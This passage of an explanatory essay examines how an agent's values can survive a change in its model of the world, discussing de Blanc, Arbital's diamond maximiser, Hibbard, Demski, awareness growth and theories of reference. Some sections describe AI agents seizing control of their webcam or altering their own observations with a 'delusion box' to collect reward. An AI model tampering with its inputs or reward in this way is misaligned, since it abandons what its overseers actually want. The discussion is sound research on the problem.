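The agent therefore goes to the right end. The example is favourable because the sensors already single out the place the agent values. Suppose its goal had been to stand in the third of the four places. We could describe that place as two steps from the left end, which is place 3 in the new corridor, or as one step from the right end, which is place 4. The same φ gives place 4 a utility of 1 and place 3 a utility of about 0.5, so the agent would go to place 4, even though nothing in its old goal favoured one description over the other.

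The runs also ended in several different local optima, solutions that no small change would improve but that may not be the best overall. An agent that ran the program once might get a worse φ and pursue a different goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. He also left open what to do if the agent's sensors changed, or if the two models used time steps of different lengths.

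### The map assigns values as well as matching states

The quantity that the method minimises doesn't include U, so the agent can't choose a translation that makes its present situation look better than it is. But for the same reason, the method can't take into account what the agent cares about.

Suppose Nora's new model has two states, a car with fuel and a car without, and φ maps both to the old state "owning a car". Then U∘φ gives both a utility of 10 (the third row of the table), so she would see no point in buying petrol. The old model had no way to represent fuel, so it provides no evidence that fuel is unimportant to her. But the formula treats distinctions missing from the old model as if they made no difference to value.

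The result could be different if φ came from predictions. If the old model implied that anyone with a car can drive to work, owning a car without fuel would look more like not owning one. The method might then divide the car without fuel equally between "owning a car", worth 10, and "not owning a car", worth 0, giving it a utility of 5. This is more sensible, but only because Nora wants a car for driving. If she collects vintage cars and never drives them, a car without fuel should still be worth 10.

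One reader of the paper made a related objection, that the translated utility can jump abruptly. Suppose a robot believes it lives on a line with ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, and the utility of each position equals its number. It then discovers that there are a hundred positions, numbered 0 to 99. If φ drops the last digit, positions 10 to 19 are all worth 1, and the utility jumps to 2 at position 20. A utility that rose steadily with position would seem much closer to what the robot wanted.

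The reader proposed starting with a probability distribution over utility functions and choosing the most probable one whose average over each group of ten positions equals that group's old utility. If smooth functions are more probable, the result might be x/10 − 0.45, which averages 1 over positions 10 to 19. A defender of U∘φ can reply that φ is probabilistic and need not produce jumps. For example, position 15 could correspond to old positions 1 and 2 with probability one half each, much as the middle of the new corridor corresponds to two places in the old one.

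That reply is correct about the formula, but it makes the slope depend on how the robot's movements happen to match the old model, whereas the complaint was about the robot's preferences. A preference for smoothness would not help Nora either. The smoothest pair of values that averages to 10 is 10 and 10, which would again leave her with no reason to buy petrol. The reader acknowledged that assumptions such as smoothness, symmetry and simplicity are themselves preferences, which the robot's designers would have to supply.

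The reader also thought that an agent would rarely have to search for φ, since evidence for a new theory usually suggests how that theory relates to the old one. Special relativity, for instance, came with a rule for combining velocities. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu 2016) treats such cases as the simpler ones, where the new model describes the same things in more detail. It distinguishes them from cases where many different structures can realise one old category, where the two theories are incommensurable, and where the context changes but the level of detail doesn't. Even in the simple cases, a rule that relates two theories' predictions doesn't determine how to divide Nora's 10 between a full tank and an empty one.

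### The diamond maximiser

These examples assume that the agent exchanges one model for another. One classification of ontological crises ranks them by the damage they do to an AI's values. A crisis that made the world incomprehensible to the AI would be harmless, while the most dangerous kind would leave its values so close to the old ones that people might not notice the change. A critic replied that an AI whose utility function and prior probabilities use the same ontology can never leave that ontology. It will either become increasingly confused or use the old terms to explain what it observes. Its utility function will still apply, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers had in mind.

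Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* works through a case of this kind. The task is to write a program, with unlimited computing power, that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The goal looks easy to define, since the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. But the programmer may face two separate difficulties:

- *Unknown substrate*: we may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. If we define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, there may be something underneath quarks.
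- *Unknown representation*: we may know exactly what a diamond is but not where the agent's model represents one.

AIXI cannot overcome the second difficulty. It considers every program that could predict its inputs. A program that predicts the images from its webcam may contain a detailed simulation of the world, but there is no general rule for finding the diamonds in that simulation. If the programmer asked for images of diamonds instead, AIXI would take control of the webcam and show it pictures of diamonds.

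To avoid this problem, Arbital describes an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms, represented in a format the programmer knows. Every carbon atom is an object of type 6, so the utility function can count the type-6 objects attached to four others. If this agent lived in our universe, it would observe quantum effects that no simple arrangement of classical atoms could produce. Its best explanation would be that a gigantic computer made of classical atoms was simulating quantum physics and sending the results to its webcam. The agent would then try to create diamonds outside the supposed simulation, and it isn't obvious what it would do to our universe.

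We might say that the agent never believed in quarks, and so gave quark universes zero probability. Or we might say that it didn't care about diamonds made of quarks, and so gave every quark universe the same utility. The agent would behave exactly the same way in either case.

A sensible agent would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and would go on making diamonds. But even this agent would have to decide whether to count carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. Its utility function couldn't distinguish the two before the agent knew about neutrons. Nora had the same problem with the fuel, and learning more physics won't solve it.

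According to Arbital, the problem of representation is likely to arise long before any discovery in fundamental physics. A realistic agent would use several levels of description, thinking about wings when it designs aeroplanes and atoms when it does chemistry, and it would often find more efficient ways to represent the same things. One suggested remedy is to restrict the agent to models with a readable causal structure and define diamonds as whatever causes pictures of diamonds. Another is to have the agent ask its programmers about doubtful cases. But the agent also has to recognise its programmers, and if it defines them as being made of classical carbon atoms, it may conclude that it has no programmers.

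A commenter on the page argued that the difficulty comes from the toy example, which makes it tempting to write down a model of the world and point at the diamonds in it. An AI that learned the word "programmer" from experience could keep using the same learning method after its model of physics changed, and its idea of what the word refers to would probably adjust along with its other beliefs. This answers the puzzle about missing programmers well, but it helps less with carbon-14, because past uses of "carbon" by people who had never heard of isotopes don't determine whether the word covers carbon-14 as well. The commenter agreed that getting agents to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem.

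### Defining utility over observations or descriptions

An agent wouldn't need to translate its utility function if its utility depended only on what it perceives. As de Blanc notes, the set of possible sequences of perceptions is one part of an agent's ontology that doesn't change. A robot that prefers a certain signal from its thermometer can keep this preference whether it thinks heat is a fluid, moving atoms or something else. But its owner wants a warm room, and the signal is only a sign of one. If the robot can produce the signal by holding a match to the thermometer, it has no reason to heat the room.

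Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau made this worry precise in 2011 with a *delusion box*, a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. Suppose the agent can get a reward of 1 at every step if it uses the box, and averages 0.8 if it doesn't. If P is the probability that the box exists, using the box is worth at least P, and ignoring it is worth at most 0.8P + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore better whenever P is above 5/6, and the agent can become almost certain that the box exists by exploring. Ring and Orseau argued that agents seeking rewards, goals or correct predictions would all use the box if those were defined by the agents' observations.

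In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the state of that model. Since the designer doesn't know in advance what the model will look like, the utility function has to start as a description, which the agent matches to something in the model it learns. For example, the description might be "John Smith is healthy", with pictures and other records to help the agent identify John Smith.

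Hibbard's first example is an environment with three on/off variables, two of which the agent can observe. The agent scores 1 whenever its guess matches "the environment variable that is not observed". The variables usually cycle through seven combinations, but each step has a 1% chance of a disruption, so the agent has to keep watching the two observable variables to guess the third. It can also overwrite its own observations. Hibbard shows that an agent that has learned the correct model won't do this, because it predicts that it would lose track of the hidden variable and guess less accurately.

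Hibbard presents this as a demonstration by example and acknowledges that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would not need to observe anything further. The main weakness for translation is that the description may match nothing in the model, or several things. Suppose the agent improves its model and discovers a fourth variable that it can't observe either. "The variable that is not observed" now fits two variables, and the utility function no longer has a definite value. A fuller description would make this less likely, but the designer would have to anticipate which distinctions a better model might introduce. Hibbard concedes that the method needs prior assumptions about the environment, but he thinks people who design agents for the physical world can usually make good ones.

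### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski traces much of the difficulty to the assumption that utility is a function of complete physical worlds. Under that assumption, if the world consists of quarks and someone values beauty, her utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks, and she needs a new detector whenever her theory of physics changes. Demski prefers to start from what the agent can think about. She forms beliefs about both tables and quarks from her experience, and she can value a proposition about tables without deriving its value from propositions about quarks, or the reverse.

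Jeffrey's theory makes this possible. If p₁, p₂ and so on are mutually exclusive and cover every way for p to be true, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy writes its averaging rule as

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

The mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied the theory's representation theorem. Its characteristic condition, which Bolker (1998) restates in *The Logic of Decision*, is that if A and B are incompatible and A is preferred to B, then "A or B" ranks between them. Nora, for example, should rank owning a car below owning one with fuel and above owning one without. The axioms also assume that any proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so there are no complete worlds whose values would determine the values of all other propositions.

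Jeffrey's theory suits an agent with a changing model better than Savage's does in one respect. Savage's agent must have preferences among all possible assignments of outcomes to states. Once "a car with a full tank" is an outcome, these include an act that would give Nora a car with a full tank in the state where the tank is empty. Jeffrey's agent has to rank only the propositions she considers possible. The 2025 post *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* calls this property austerity and defends Jeffrey's theory partly because of it.

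When Nora learns about fuel, she can therefore keep "I own a car" at 10 and add two new propositions. But Jeffrey's formula requires only that ⅔ of one new value plus ⅓ of the other equal 10, which is the same equation as before. If she later decides that fuel is as likely as not, the formula doesn't determine whether she should keep the 10 and revise the two new values, or keep the 14 and the 2 and let the 10 fall to 8. The second is right if she wants the car for driving, but she has to know that already. Demski's approach lets her keep a value when physics no longer includes its object, but it doesn't determine how to extend that value to distinctions she has only just learned to make.

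A reviewer of Demski's post similarly objected that a complete solution would have to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and explain how the desirability of those propositions changes with observation. Demski hoped that *logical induction*, a theory of reasoning under limited computing power, could help. It lets an agent revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit by betting. The reviewer didn't think the post had shown that logical induction would help.

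Demski's second argument concerns utility functions that no program can compute from a complete description of the world. Suppose an agent gets 10 points if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads an endless history in which the agent never presses the button will never finish, because the press might always come later. But the agent can estimate its utility as it goes along. If it gives a probability of ½ to never pressing the button, ¼ to first pressing it on day one, ⅛ to first pressing it on day two, and so on, its expected utility starts at 0 and falls to −3.3 after one day without a press and to −6 after two.

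The reviewer replied that these estimates can be uncomputable too. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can easily simulate any number of days, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the machine ever presses the button. The reviewer also doubted that we need uncomputable utility functions. This part of the dispute matters little for Nora, because her values are easy to compute once she has decided what they are.

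### Trading probability against value

Jeffrey's theory has a further feature that complicates any attempt to carry over values alone. As Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory*, an agent's preferences don't determine a single probability function. Suppose Nora is certain that she owns a car but not whether it has fuel. These two descriptions give her the same preferences:

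| | Probability of fuel | Desirability with fuel | Desirability without fuel | Desirability of owning the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First description | 2/3 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| Second description | 1/2 | 18 | 2 | 10 |

The second treats fuel as less likely and more valuable. With so few propositions, agreement is easy to arrange, but the same can be done for any number of them. We can replace the probability and desirability of every proposition X by

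P′(X) = P(X) · (c·Des(X) + d)

Des′(X) = (a·Des(X) + b) / (c·Des(X) + d)

and keep every preference, as long as ad − bc is positive, c·Des(X) + d is positive for every X, and c·Des(X) + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain. The second row comes from the first with a = 7/8, b = 5/4, c = −1/16 and d = 13/8. If c is 0, the probabilities stay the same and the formula reduces to the familiar change of scale and zero point. Otherwise, some of what we had counted as belief now counts as value.

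Savage's theory avoids this by requiring an outcome to be equally good in every state, which lets us derive a unique probability function from an agent's preferences. The drawback is that the agent must rank impossible acts. Nora may not need Savage's theory, since she can presumably tell how likely she thinks fuel is without consulting her preferences. But an observer who knows only how she ranks propositions can't tell whether to carry 14 or 18 into her new model.

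### Valuing computations

The reviewer of Demski's post also denied that we have to give up utility functions to solve the problem of ontology, and cited *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a theory developed by Vanessa Kosoy. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and judges each option by its lowest expected value across the set. In the physicalist version, the agent's utility depends on which computations the universe is running and on their results.

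Descriptions of computations don't have to change when our physics does. A calculator and an abacus can both multiply 7 by 8. Whether we think a system consists of atoms or of quantum fields, we can still ask if it is performing that calculation. If a person's mind is a kind of computation, an agent that values her thoughts and experiences could go on valuing them after a revolution in physics.

Utility functions in this theory have to obey a *monotonicity principle*, under which running another computation can never make things worse. Someone who thinks a mind in agony is worse than no mind at all can't express this directly, and the reviewer calls the principle the theory's main drawback. The theory is also less useful to anyone who values something other than a computation. Simulating a diamond doesn't produce one, so the diamond maximiser would still have to find out which arrangements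 of quantum fields count as diamonds.

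## Possibilities the old utility function never ranked

When Nora learned that cars need fuel, her old value for owning a car still constrained the new ones, because they had to average to 10. Her old values place no such constraint on a possibility that lay wholly outside her old model. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish the two cases with the example of a trip to the cinema. Someone expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. If she realises that the language could be easy or hard, she divides possibilities she already had, which is *refinement*. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she adds a possibility that excludes the old ones, which is *expansion*. Both are forms of *awareness growth*, in which someone conceives of a possibility that her model had left out.

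### A function that returns "I don't know"

An agent's utility function may also fail to rank possibilities she can describe perfectly well. This is Dai's partial utility function problem. *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans* illustrates it with Eliezer Yudkowsky's question of whether it would be worse to torture one person for fifty years or to put a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, with more than seven trillion 3s in it. Dai's everyday model includes everything in the scenario (people, specks and pain), but his utility function returns "I don't know".

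One missing value can prevent an agent from comparing two options. Suppose a safe option is worth 6, and a risky one has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance of an outcome the old utility function never ranked. If we call the missing value x, the risky option is worth 9.9 + 0.01x. The agent can still choose it if she is sure that x is above −390. If both options carried the same 1% chance, x would cancel and she wouldn't need it. But the outcomes that people can't rank are often extreme, and it is hard to defend any bound on their value. For example, if every speck counts for the same tiny amount, a one-in-a-trillion chance of 3^^^3 specks outweighs any ordinary disaster.

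Dai says that "I don't know" is itself a simplification. Our utility function may instead return an essentially random number outside the range where it gives sensible answers. This seems worse, because the agent gets no warning. Someone who multiplies the badness of one speck by the number of people will get a definite total, whether or not she cares about specks in that way.

### Keeping the old odds and the old utilities

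The economists Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, worked out what an agent can keep when her awareness grows. They construct states from acts and consequences, so each state specifies what every available act would lead to. Two acts and two possible consequences give four states. Discovering a third consequence raises the number to nine, while discovering a third act instead raises it to eight, because each old state splits in two. Their example of a new consequence is from Columbus's voyage. He could plan for shipwreck, for turning back and for reaching India, but not for finding a new continent.

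Suppose Nora is about to flip a coin for the car, worth 10, or the bus pass, worth 8, and gives each a probability of 0.5. She then learns that the coin might land on its edge, in which case she will get a share in a sailing boat, something she had never thought of owning. If she gives this a probability of 1%, 99% is left for the car and the pass. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep the ratio of their probabilities the same, so each gets 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. If she later rules out the edge, ordinary Bayesian updating returns both probabilities to 0.5.

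The result depends on two axioms that connect her old and new preferences:

- *Awareness consistency*: if two acts have the same results in every new state, she ranks them as she ranked them before.
- *Invariant risk preferences*: she ranks lotteries over the old outcomes as she ranked them before.

Karni and Vierø prove that an expected-utility maximiser who satisfies both keeps the ratios between her old probabilities, and that her new utility function agrees with the old one on every old outcome. Nora can therefore keep her 10 and her 8. In later work, they replaced expected utility with the weaker assumption that an agent's choices reflect a single set of probabilities, so someone who weighs risks differently could also keep the ratios.

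The theorem supplies neither the 1% nor the value of the boat. Karni and Vierø admit that they can't predict the probability of a new event, and reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't supply a prior either. The missing utility matters more here. If the boat is worth b, the flip is now worth

0.495 × 10 + 0.495 × 8 + 0.01b = 8.91 + 0.01b

If Nora is offered something worth 8.95 instead, she should flip if b is above 4 and decline if it is below. The axioms allow any value of b. They also assume that, once she knows about the boat, she has complete preferences over lotteries that include it, so we could find b by asking her to compare the boat with such lotteries, as we did with the traveller and Bangkok. But this helps only an agent who can already rank the new outcome, which Dai can't do.

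Karni and Vierø (2016) assign a utility to consequences that the agent can't yet imagine and that may not exist. This could explain why one person explores and another stays at home. But this utility measures the agent's attitude to surprises in general, so when she discovers something new, such as a boat, she still has to decide what it is worth.

### When the utilities change as well

Karni and Vierø's agent can discover new outcomes but never divides an old one. Dietrich (2016), in *Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness*, allows both, and treats each outcome the agent conceives as a set of finer outcomes that she may not distinguish. He extends Savage's axioms to this setting and derives rules for revising probabilities and utilities. When awareness changes, the ratios between the probabilities of surviving events stay the same. The utilities of surviving outcomes may change only in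 scale and zero point, so the ratios between their differences also stay the same.

Suppose an agent divides scores from 0 to 100 into four bands and values each band by its rank, from 1 to 4. If she then splits the third band in two, the top band's utility rises from 4 to 5, while the lowest two keep 1 and 2. The gap in utility between the second band and the top used to be twice the gap between the first and the second, and now it is three times that gap. Dietrich's rule for utilities excludes this change, which happens even though she has learned nothing about any of those three bands.

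The rule doesn't restrict how the value of a divided outcome relates to the values of its parts. An agent could follow it and still value "owning a car" above both owning one with fuel and owning one without. Dietrich calls an agent "classical" if her coarse utilities are averages of finer ones. He doubts that someone with limited awareness could be classical, since she would need the distinctions she lacks to calculate the average. If he is right, even the equation that constrained Nora's two values for the car was an extra assumption.

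### Cases where the old odds should shift

Suppose you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You give a probability of 0.9 to an affair and 0.1 to their being warm friends. Someone then suggests that they may be planning you a surprise party, which hadn't occurred to you. If you give the party a probability of 0.5, an affair falls to 0.45 and warm friendship, which now includes the party, rises to 0.55. The odds of an affair have gone from 9 to 1 in favour to 11 to 9 against. Steele and Stefánsson, who devised the story, think this change is perfectly rational. In their example of refinement, the woman choosing a film realises that its language could be easy or hard. She expects the cinema's simple-minded owner to pick a film with easy language, and she associates easy language with thrillers, so a thriller should now seem more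 likely to her than before, relative to a comedy.

One could try to save the rule by applying it only when the new possibility is no evidence for one old proposition over another. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues that a restriction of this kind, which Steele and Stefánsson had proposed elsewhere, doesn't work either. In one of her examples, you are staying with Bob, a tenant who lives with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. In another, you are about to see a coin toss, and you believe that every tails side shows a lion. Then you realise that there may be another tenant, or that some coins show Stonehenge on the tails side. If each new possibility gets a probability of 0.2, the sensible revisions are these:

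| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord / Bob / another tenant | 0.5 / 0.5 / – | 0.4 / 0.4 / 0.2 |
| Heads / lion / Stonehenge | 0.5 / 0.5 / – | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 |

The probability that a tenant is singing rises to 0.6, while the probability of tails stays at 0.5. The two problems have the same form, so no rule that uses only the old probabilities can give both answers.

Mahtani concludes that people have attitudes to possibilities they haven't consciously considered. For example, a first-time visitor to Bob's flat would be only mildly surprised by another tenant, but a close friend who had often stayed there would be astonished. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that we should first work out how the agent's set of possibilities changes, and only then ask how her beliefs extend to the new set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends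 ordinary Bayesianism and holds that all awareness growth is refinement, which is possible if the agent had a catch-all such as "something else" from the start. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the agent could make sense of a catch-all, because she has no list of everything it would cover.

Mahtani's point may apply to values too. If Nora has always loved wind and water, perhaps she was disposed to like the boat before anyone mentioned it. Her old utility function would then have been an incomplete record of her values, and she could fill the gap by learning more about herself.

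### Do risk preferences stay fixed?

*Past Experience of Uncertainty Affects Risk Aversion* (Mengel, Tsakas and Vostroknutov, 2015) tests the assumption that becoming aware of new possibilities does not change a person's attitude to risk. More than 500 participants chose between a sure outcome and a lottery in each of 32 periods. For the first 16 periods, some had full information about the lottery, some knew the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, and some knew neither the probabilities nor all the possible outcomes. The last 16 periods were the same for everyone. In those periods, participants who had started without knowing all the outcomes chose high-variance lotteries less often than the others.

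In *Does Exposure to Unawareness Affect Risk Preferences?*, Ma and Schipper (2017) ran a three-phase experiment with five treatments that differed only in the second phase. Because the first and third phases were identical, they could compare each participant's choices before and after the second phase, as well as compare the treatment groups. They found no significant effect in either comparison.

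The designs differ enough that both results could be right. Mengel and colleagues compared groups only after the exposure, while Ma and Schipper also had a baseline for each person, which is closer to what the axiom is about. Some of Ma and Schipper's participants knew that there were outcomes they hadn't been told about, and a warning may make surprises less unsettling. Ma and Schipper also describe their result as preliminary, and failing to find an effect doesn't rule out a modest one.

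Even the positive result is hard to interpret. Mengel and colleagues' participants may have become more averse to risk, or they may have started to suspect that the experimenters' descriptions left something out. In the second case, their beliefs changed, but their utilities could have stayed the same. Nobody in either experiment faced an unfamiliar kind of outcome, such as Nora's boat, so neither experiment shows how people come to value one.

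### Finding out what an experience is worth

The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that we can learn what some experiences are like only by having them, and that some also change what we care about. Tasting durian for the first time is an experience of the first kind, and having a child can be both. If Paul is right, someone who has never had a child can't assign a value to having one by imagining it, so she can't use expected utility in the usual way to decide whether to have one.

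Richard Pettigrew replied that she can treat the unknown value as she treats any other unknown fact. Suppose Nora reads about people like herself, and concludes that there is a 70% chance that parenthood would be worth 20 to her and a 30% chance that it would be worth −10. Its expected utility is

0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × (−10) = 11

which beats remaining childless if that is worth 8. Paul's answer is that someone who decides in this way lets other people's reports replace her own perspective on what her life should be like.

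Pettigrew's method works well for durian, because how Nora would react to the taste is already a fact about her, and other people's reactions are evidence of it. It is less reliable for parenthood, because the parents' reports have to be on her scale and people's utilities have no common unit. If the parents' numbers are twice as large as hers would be for the same strength of feeling, parenthood is worth only 5.5 and she should remain childless. And if a child would change what she cares about, the 20 and the −10 are the utilities of two different women she might become, and she needs a reason to base her decision on their utilities. Nobody can report what 3^^^3 specks were like, so the method has no such evidence to use in that case.

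### What to do about a missing value

Dai could extend his utility function with a principle, such as adding up the specks. This would always give him an answer, but many principles fit the cases he can already judge. Suppose the badness of n specks is n on one view and n/(1 + n/10²⁰) on another. For a billion people, the two differ by one part in a hundred billion. For 3^^^3 people, the badness is 3^^^3 on the first view and just under 10²⁰ on the second. If fifty years of torture has a badness of 10²¹ on the same scale, the specks are worse on the first view and the torture is worse on the second. Dai could not have used his ordinary judgments about specks to decide between the two views. A similar problem arises when a trained system extends a concept to unfamiliar cases.

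He could instead keep both functions and act only when they agree. This would be enough for many everyday decisions, just as the agent with the risky option only needed to know that x was above −390. But it gives him no answer to Yudkowsky's question, and if he has to choose anyway, he needs another rule.

Deferring the choice is attractive when the agent expects to learn something. Nora could go sailing before she decides what the boat is worth. The post *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that an agent who commits early may later discover a consideration that would have changed the plan. Its main concern is that an advanced AI might commit to a bargaining strategy before it had conceived of certain attitudes to fairness. This is a difficulty for updateless decision theory, which requires the earliest commitment of all. Waiting also has disadvantages, and the agent may never learn enough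 to fill some gaps in its utility function.

Finally, the agent may conclude that she has no preference to find, which is different from being indifferent. If Nora were indifferent between the boat and the bus pass, adding a dollar to the pass would make her prefer it, but if she can't compare them, the extra dollar may not help her choose. Her preferences are then incomplete, so they violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and no single utility function represents them. If she wants to carry her values over as they are, she has to leave the boat and the pass unranked, and she can't use a decision rule that needs a number for every outcome.

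## When is something in the new theory the thing that was valued?

Nora's sailing boat was a new thing to which she had not yet assigned a value. An agent in an ontological crisis has the opposite problem, because she values something that isn't in her new theory and has to decide whether anything in it is the thing she valued. *Rescuing a value* means continuing to value a thing after learning that it is made of something unexpected or otherwise differs from what one had supposed.

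### Warmth and moving particles

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, defends rescue as the default response. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake. They want the world outside them to be warm, much as we want our friends to be happy and not just to seem happy. Scientists then prove that heat is disordered kinetic energy, the energy of particles moving and colliding at random. However fast these people imagine the particles moving, the image doesn't feel warm. They could conclude that the universe contains no real warmth and that their nerves have been fooling them. Yudkowsky's case against this conclusion has four steps:

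1. People's feelings attach automatically to their everyday picture of the world, in which warmth is a basic quality. It is no surprise that a picture of particles doesn't arouse them.
2. "Heat consists of moving particles" describes the world. "Only a basic quality could be worth valuing" is a claim about what to value, and it doesn't follow from the description.
3. Nobody had any right to expect the lowest level of physics to match the everyday picture, so anyone who valued only what is basic was bound to be disappointed.
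4. Therefore, when a valued thing turns out to be composed of something else, people should by default feel about the something else as they felt about the thing.

The second step is hard to dispute, but the third is weaker than it looks. A man who wants everyone to adore him is also bound to be disappointed, but it doesn't follow that he just wanted some people to like him. The fourth step is therefore a further principle about what to value, and Yudkowsky presents it as one. This principle is easy to accept for heat because moving particles do what warmth was supposed to do, such as melting ice and spreading from hot things to cold ones, and a warm summer is still better than a cold winter.

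Yudkowsky distinguishes three agents who might learn that heat is the motion of particles. The first is confused, because she has feelings about warmth that she can't connect with particles, and wants to resolve the tension. The second has erased all her feelings about warmth and is indifferent to it. The third feels about moving particles as the first feels about warmth. Yudkowsky admits that the second and third agents are equally consistent, so a wish for consistency gives the confused agent no reason to become one rather than the other. He appeals instead to her intuition that it isn't very sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. But someone who gives up warmth still has plenty of other things to value, so this intuition gives her a reason to keep valuing heat only if the reasoning that eliminates warmth would eliminate everything else as well.

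The argument also uses the word "should", which may itself need rescuing if people took it to refer to some basic property of rightness that doesn't exist. Yudkowsky accepts that one could call this circular, but he prefers to call it self-consistent, since people who have rescued "should" will still think they should have done so.

### Going back behind a mistaken theory

Before physicists understood heat as motion, many thought it was a fluid called caloric. Suppose someone had decided that caloric was what made warmth good. When the theory fails, he could stop valuing warmth, or he could look for whatever most resembles caloric, which might be electricity. Yudkowsky suggests that he go back to the feelings he had before he adopted the theory and attach them to moving particles.

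A believer who thinks "good" means "willed by God" has similar options if she loses her faith. She can despair, find the nearest thing to a God and obey that, or return to the feelings that made God's commands seem good and use them to work out what to value now. Yudkowsky thinks each option is consistent once she has adopted it, and that a confused person might reasonably find the last most appealing.

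It is harder to say which beliefs a person should set aside when working out what she values. Yudkowsky describes Alice, who believes in private property and is troubled to learn that property is made of atoms and that her own body constantly exchanges atoms with the air. Her theory of property never depended on a factual mistake, so she can keep it and say that she owns a changing collection of atoms. But Christian theology seems to have contributed to the movement against slavery, so someone might believe in equal rights because she was taught that God created all souls equal. If she set aside the theology, she might lose her belief in equal rights too.

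Yudkowsky considers three policies but doesn't choose between them. One could preserve people's moral theories wherever this isn't too much of a stretch, distrust any theories that people reached by fragile reasoning, or keep only the original feelings. One suggestion is to work out where each policy leads and let somebody reject a result that horrifies them. But the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by a future in which people thought little of a glorious death in battle.

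### Several things that almost fit

David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) gives an exact account of when something in the world counts as the thing an old term named. Lewis replaces the terms the theory introduced with variables and looks for whatever satisfies the result. A simple theory of heat might become "x flows from hotter things to cooler ones, x melts ice, and x makes our hands feel warm". If exactly one thing satisfies this, "heat" names it. If nothing comes close, the term names nothing, as with "phlogiston", the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning things gave off. If something comes close enough, Lewis suggests treating a slightly weaker theory as the one that defined the term. For example, caloric theorists also believed that heat could not be created or destroyed. That isn't true of particle motion, but particle motion satisfies the remaining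 conditions.

Lewis concluded in 1970 that if several things satisfy the theory, the term names nothing, because he saw no way to choose between them that wasn't arbitrary. He thought scientists could reasonably hope to avoid such cases, but people who want to rescue a value may not be able to. Even Yudkowsky's example of heat is less simple than it looks. A cold lake contains far more disordered kinetic energy than a cup of hot tea because it has many more particles, so the average energy per particle matches warmth better than the total does. But a few hundred kilometres above the ground, the air can be hotter than 1,000°C by this measure and still be too thin to warm a hand. People who have lived only at ground level have never had to decide whether such air is warm in the sense they valued.

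Newton's "mass" is the standard example of a term that nearly fits two things in the new theory. Relativity distinguishes an object's proper mass, which is the same for every observer, from its relativistic mass, which increases with its speed. Newton held that an object's mass doesn't depend on its speed, which is true only of proper mass. He also held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is exactly true only of relativistic mass. *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (Field 1973) therefore argues that the term doesn't determinately refer to either. In the words of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it "partially refers" to both.

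Suppose a collector in Newton's day wanted to own as much mass as possible. A lump with a proper mass of 3 kg has a relativistic mass of 5 kg when it moves at 80% of the speed of light. Whether accelerating the lump adds to his collection depends on which kind of mass he wanted, and he never distinguished the two. Rivadulla argues in *The Newtonian limit of relativity theory and the rationality of theory change* that "mass" did not change its reference, because relativity itself supports treating mass as a characteristic property of an object. This is a good reason to use the word for proper mass, as most physicists now do, but it doesn't show what the collector wanted. If he wanted mass because he liked objects that hit hard, relativistic mass would suit him better.

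We could try to choose by looking only at the conditions in which the old theory worked. Rivat (2025), in *How theoretical terms effectively refer*, proposes that a term in physics refers successfully if we can specify its referent within the range where the theory is accurate. This criterion may show that Newton was talking about something real, but it won't help the collector choose, because Newton's theory is accurate at low speeds, where the two masses are almost equal. At the Earth's orbital speed, they differ by about five parts in a billion.

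Another approach is to say that a term refers to whatever caused people to introduce it, even if they described it wrongly. Hao notes in *Refining the Causal Descriptivist Theory for Scientific Terms* that critics think this makes reference too easy. If "God" referred to whatever caused religious experiences, and the cause turned out to be a pattern of activity in the brain, then believers would have been right that God exists, though few of them would think this vindicated their faith.

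Norton (2017), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, explains why some terms survive a change of theory better than others. A term's reference is stable when the candidate meanings are far apart and unstable when they are close together. If a bag of coins weighs 51 grams and each coin weighs about 5, we conclude that it contains ten coins, because no other whole number fits better. But a small change to the definition of a mathematical function usually gives a different function. Armstrong draws a similar contrast for values in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). A car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but it may be unclear how to extend a concept after an extreme change of ontology.

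Finding the thing that was valued is harder than finding what a term refers to, because a person may have valued something for just one of its features. Lewis's method selects the thing that fits a theory best overall, which could lack that feature even when a worse fit has it.

### Nihilism as a reply

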